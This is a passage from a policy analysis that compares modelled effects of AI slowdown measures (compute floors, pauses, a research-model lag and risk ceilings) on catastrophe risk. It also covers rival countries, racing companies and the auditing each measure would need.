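|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 58.6 lower | 15 to 71 lower |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 54.8 lower | 21 to 68 lower |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12.3 lower | 6 to 17 lower |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 lower | 24 higher to 74 lower |
| Research-model lag | 6.8 lower | 12 higher to 36 lower |
| More safety compute taken from customers, with no delay | 29.1 lower | 7 to 44 lower |

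In these results, how compute is used affects risk more than the length of the delay does. Moving compute from customers to safety research causes no delay, yet in the main scenario it lowers the risk about four times as much as a year's delay from the lag. The two pauses cause equal delay, but their risks differ by more than 40 points.

The comparison between floors and the lag is a little unfair because the floors raise the safety share from 5 to 25 percent, while Gan's version of the lag leaves it at 5. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could combine the lag with a minimum share for safety research, which might do much better than the lag alone.

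The risk ceiling has the widest range, because even a low monthly risk adds up if weak safety research keeps a company at high capability for many months. The ceiling in Gan's scenario would by itself permit a 77 percent chance of catastrophe over 30 months.

Whether a ceiling raises the risk also depends on how one scales the danger. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, and the danger is scaled so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk, his standard ceiling raises the risk to about 82 percent. If productivity is halved but each model is as dangerous as before, the ceiling lowers the risk from 93.5 percent to 88.1 percent. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the ceiling raises the risk under either scaling. A ceiling is therefore a poor choice for a government that suspects safety research is going badly.

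### Compute overhang

An early pause can lower the risk even without any safety research, because compute keeps growing while the company waits. In Gan's model, a company that stops for the first 12 months of the takeoff period resumes with four times as much compute, which makes its research twice as fast at an elasticity of one half. It then covers the capability range in about 11 months instead of 18, so it spends less time running each of the dangerous later models. Waiting adds 0.028 to the total hazard, because the first Automated Coder is fairly safe to run, while the faster progress afterwards removes 0.201.

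The same pause does harm if it starts after about month 13, because the company would then spend the year running a model so dangerous that the faster progress afterwards could not make up for the risk. Starting it in month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

People usually worry about a compute overhang for the opposite reason, that progress will be dangerously fast once a restriction ends. Gan's result relies on the assumption that a given step is equally dangerous at any speed. He acknowledges that catching up quickly could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed. That seems plausible, since testers would have less time to examine each new model.

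The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. Its plan for such an agreement therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction". It considers this less important for domestic rules, which it expects to last about a year.

An overhang also leaves less time for safety research after the pause. Gan assumes that safety research continues at half its usual speed if all compute goes to serving customers, because some of that research needs no dedicated compute. A 12-month pause at the start would then produce six months' worth of safety knowledge, and the 11 months afterwards would produce 11 more. The total of 17 is slightly less than the 18 months' worth a company would gain at full speed without pausing. If the freed research compute goes to safety instead, the total is about 37 months'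 worth.

A government can prevent the rush by capping research at one eighth of a company's compute when work resumes. A company that is a year behind needs that share to follow the full-speed path, and the rest can go to safety research or customers. In Gan's main scenario, a pause that moves research compute to safety leaves a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the company resumes at the original pace. The chance is 20 percent if a similar pause starts six weeks later and the company then returns to the full research share.

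### Early or late delay

The AI Futures Project prefers delay to come late because it expects more capable AI systems to help with governance and with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. This preference is why it objects to constant compute floors and ranks a well-run risk ceiling above the lag.

Gan agrees that most of the danger comes late, with three quarters of it in the last three months of his scenario. But he draws a different conclusion about when to pause, because safety knowledge gained at the start protects every later model, including the most dangerous ones. In his main scenario, a 12-month pause at the very beginning works at least as well as one at any later date.

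Much of the disagreement comes down to two assumptions, which Gan varies:

| How productive safety research becomes | All early knowledge still protects later models | Half of it does |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Best to pause at once | Best to pause at month 2.1 |
| Triples over the takeoff period | Best to pause at once | Best to pause at month 9.2 |

Either change alone makes almost no difference. With both changes, waiting until month 9.2 to pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause. Even month 9.2 is early by the AI Futures Project's standards, because the company would be less than a fifth of the way through the capability range.

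Tripling may be too low an estimate, though. In the same scenario, better models make capability research ten times as productive. If they helped safety research as much, and little of what researchers learned from early models applied to later ones, the case for waiting would be much stronger.

Another difference is whether danger is counted after the takeoff period ends. Gan's main scenario counts none, on the view that a top-expert-dominating AI still under human control could help align its successors. Knowledge gained in the final weeks therefore does almost nothing to lower the counted risk. When Gan lets the final model's state hazard continue, the ceiling lowers the risk by 52 points instead of 10.5, and the lag lowers it by 30 instead of 7.

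Late pauses also look bad in Gan's model because a paused company keeps running its latest AI system. Withdrawing the system during the pause would avoid some of the state hazard, but the company would lose the system's help with safety research, which is one of the main reasons for pausing late.

Floors seem the safer choice for a government that cannot settle these questions. In three versions that favour late delay, safety research improves with capability, safety research grows with compute, or the final model remains dangerous. Floors lower the risk by 63 to 71 points in those versions, and the ceiling lowers it by 52 to 74. In the versions where safety research is weak, floors still help but the ceiling does harm. The advantage of floors depends on the safety compute going to real safety research, which auditors would have to check.

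The AI Futures Project also gives practical reasons not to wait. A government that plans to act later may change its mind. By the time everyone agrees that the Automated Coder has arrived, companies may have passed more dangerous milestones. Early restrictions would also give officials experience and set a precedent for stronger ones.

### A rival that keeps going

If one country slows its research alone, it may only let a foreign rival catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt. Much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, and that progress would slow as the lead shrank.

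In his paper on agreements, Gan models this with a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where G is the gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes per month. In Gan's fitted scenario, δ is 10.6 percent and diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

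Gan worked backwards to this large diffusion share from the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time, so it is not independent evidence for the 12-month figure. With the simpler formula above, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94 percent if the lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight.

#### When restraint raises global risk

If both countries go at full speed, the global probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario is 80 percent. A risk ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe from the leader's own development from 75 to 65 percent, but it raises the global probability to 97 percent. The lag lowers the leader's figure to 68 percent and raises the global probability to 87 percent. Both measures slow the leader late in the takeoff period, which allows the follower to catch up at high capability while its safety research runs at half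 the leader's usual speed.

A racing rival makes the choice of measure important, but other kinds of restraint still reduce the global risk in this scenario. Floors that leave 5 percent of compute for capability research and reserve 25 percent for safety lower it to 41 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader, with research compute moved to safety, lowers it to 29 percent, although a longer pause would let the follower overtake.

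All of these figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when either one completes the takeoff period, perhaps because it can then defend against the other's AI. For a 24-month pause by both countries, Gan gets a global risk of 7 percent under that assumption, and 79 percent if the follower's development remains dangerous until it finishes too.

#### Less to copy and more time for security

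The AI Futures Project points out that a slower leader gives its rivals less to copy. That is a good reason to doubt that China gains a month for every month the United States delays, but it does not refute Gan's result. In his model, diffusion already slows as the gap closes, and the ceiling and the lag still raise global risk.

Its argument about security adds a factor that Gan's baseline leaves out. American companies are far from secure against state attackers, so China might steal superhuman systems soon after an American company built them. Slowing capability research while rushing to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead at that point. Gan's figures give some idea of the possible gain. Halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 and allow a longer pause, which would lower the global risk from 29 to 18 percent. He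 does not estimate the cost of halving diffusion or say whether anyone could do it.

China might adopt similar rules because it also wants safe development. If it did not, the project says, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. The government would then need to know how close China is, and a rival might hide its best models.

### Rivals in the same country

American companies face the same problem with each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize. Each gains from arriving early, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all of them have. When they race, they finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research shares, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk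 to 4.1 percent.

The 18 months is an assumption, since Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would choose his usual research share of 50 percent. The interesting result is how much slower the companies would want to go if they acted together. But the common rule ignores losses to customers, and it leaves only about 0.06 percent of compute for capability research. By the calculations in his paper on agreements, a foreign rival would overtake companies going this slowly after about 14 months.

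One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its competitors only partly slow down. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also leaves most of the danger. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety but could still race, the risk would be 53.6 percent. Gan similarly expects the White House accord to leave the race unchanged, because its audits may improve safety but each company still gains as much from going faster.

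Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes a broader case for restraint. He argues that safety progress takes time even if AI systems do most of the work, and that humanity could lose control permanently if companies do not have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. In his view, people who accept that this could happen but reject any significant slowdown have no plan for surviving it. He wants governments to build the ability to slow down even if they do not yet know whether they will need it.

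He says a company or country acting alone can either "burn a lead", using an advantage over its rivals to spend more time on safety without falling behind, or drop out of the race. Neither option stops its rivals, and a lead may provide little extra time if everyone is racing. He therefore puts more hope in domestic regulation, which can slow all the companies in a country together. He thinks it reasonable to demand safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and to have a neutral third party certify them.

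#### Whether rivals would both prefer to wait

Carlsmith also questions the idea that rivals must race whatever the others do. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent if one of two countries rushes to build superintelligence alone, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the other country holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which could easily outweigh the benefit of winning. The countries would then be in what game theorists call a stag hunt, where each slows down if it expects the other to and races if it expects the other to race.

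In his paper on agreements, Gan assumes the opposite, that each country would prefer to advance secretly while the other waits. In his example, advancing alone has a value of 3.2 and mutual restraint 2.5, assuming a country that advances alone faces a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 50 percent, Carlsmith's figure, the value of advancing alone falls to 1.7 and neither country would want to break the agreement. Restraint becomes the better choice above about 34 percent. Whether a pause between rivals needs intensive monitoring may therefore depend on how dangerous each government believes its own AI is, and Carlsmith acknowledges that some governments might not take the danger seriously at all.

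He acknowledges that restraint has its own risks. International restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage, and a badly executed slowdown could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. He accepts that these harms could outweigh the benefits of the available measures even while a significant risk of losing control remains.

### Which measures could be ready first

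The AI Futures Project would start with a temporary pause because that is the simplest measure to enforce, then move to floors or the lag, and eventually to a risk ceiling. This is nearly the reverse of a ladder of alert tiers, which normally starts with mild measures and ends with a halt. The project expects preparation to make pacing less burdensome and more effective.

| Measure | What the government needs beforehand |
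|---|---|
| Temporary pause | A way to confirm that compute serves customers or sits idle |
| Compute floors | Auditors inside companies, tested rules for publishing safety research, and reliable capability measurements |
| Research-model lag | Auditors who can recognise AI research in a model's activity |
| Risk ceiling | Several competent assessors who can put numbers on catastrophic risk |

The milder measures need more preparation because someone has to tell the research they allow from the research they forbid. If the auditors are not ready when a low alert tier goes off, the government may have to choose between doing nothing and ordering the halt it meant to keep in reserve. The project would go straight to floors or the lag only if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away to leave time to set up those measures.

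The pause that is easiest to enforce sends all compute to customers, but it adds little safety. In Gan's main scenario, it lowers the risk by 12 points, compared with 55 for a pause that moves research compute to safety. That second pause requires auditors to distinguish safety research from capability research, a difficulty that also makes floors hard to enforce. The AI Futures Project would like to include safety research in a pause if possible.

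A pause across several countries would be more complicated. The project expects that, without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because none could quickly verify how the others were using theirs. Agreeing on auditors would also take longer than it would within one country.

Much of the preparation can happen before any alert. The project recommends that the government and companies try all of these measures now, not only the minimum share for safety research. They could also choose auditors and decide what access the auditors will have. Creating a government agency with the power to compel audits might take an act of Congress. Members of the project disagree about whether strong restrictions would already be worthwhile, but all support a moderate trial. Their median estimates for when the Automated Coder will arrive range from 2027 to 2030,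 so the auditors might have to be ready within a year or two.
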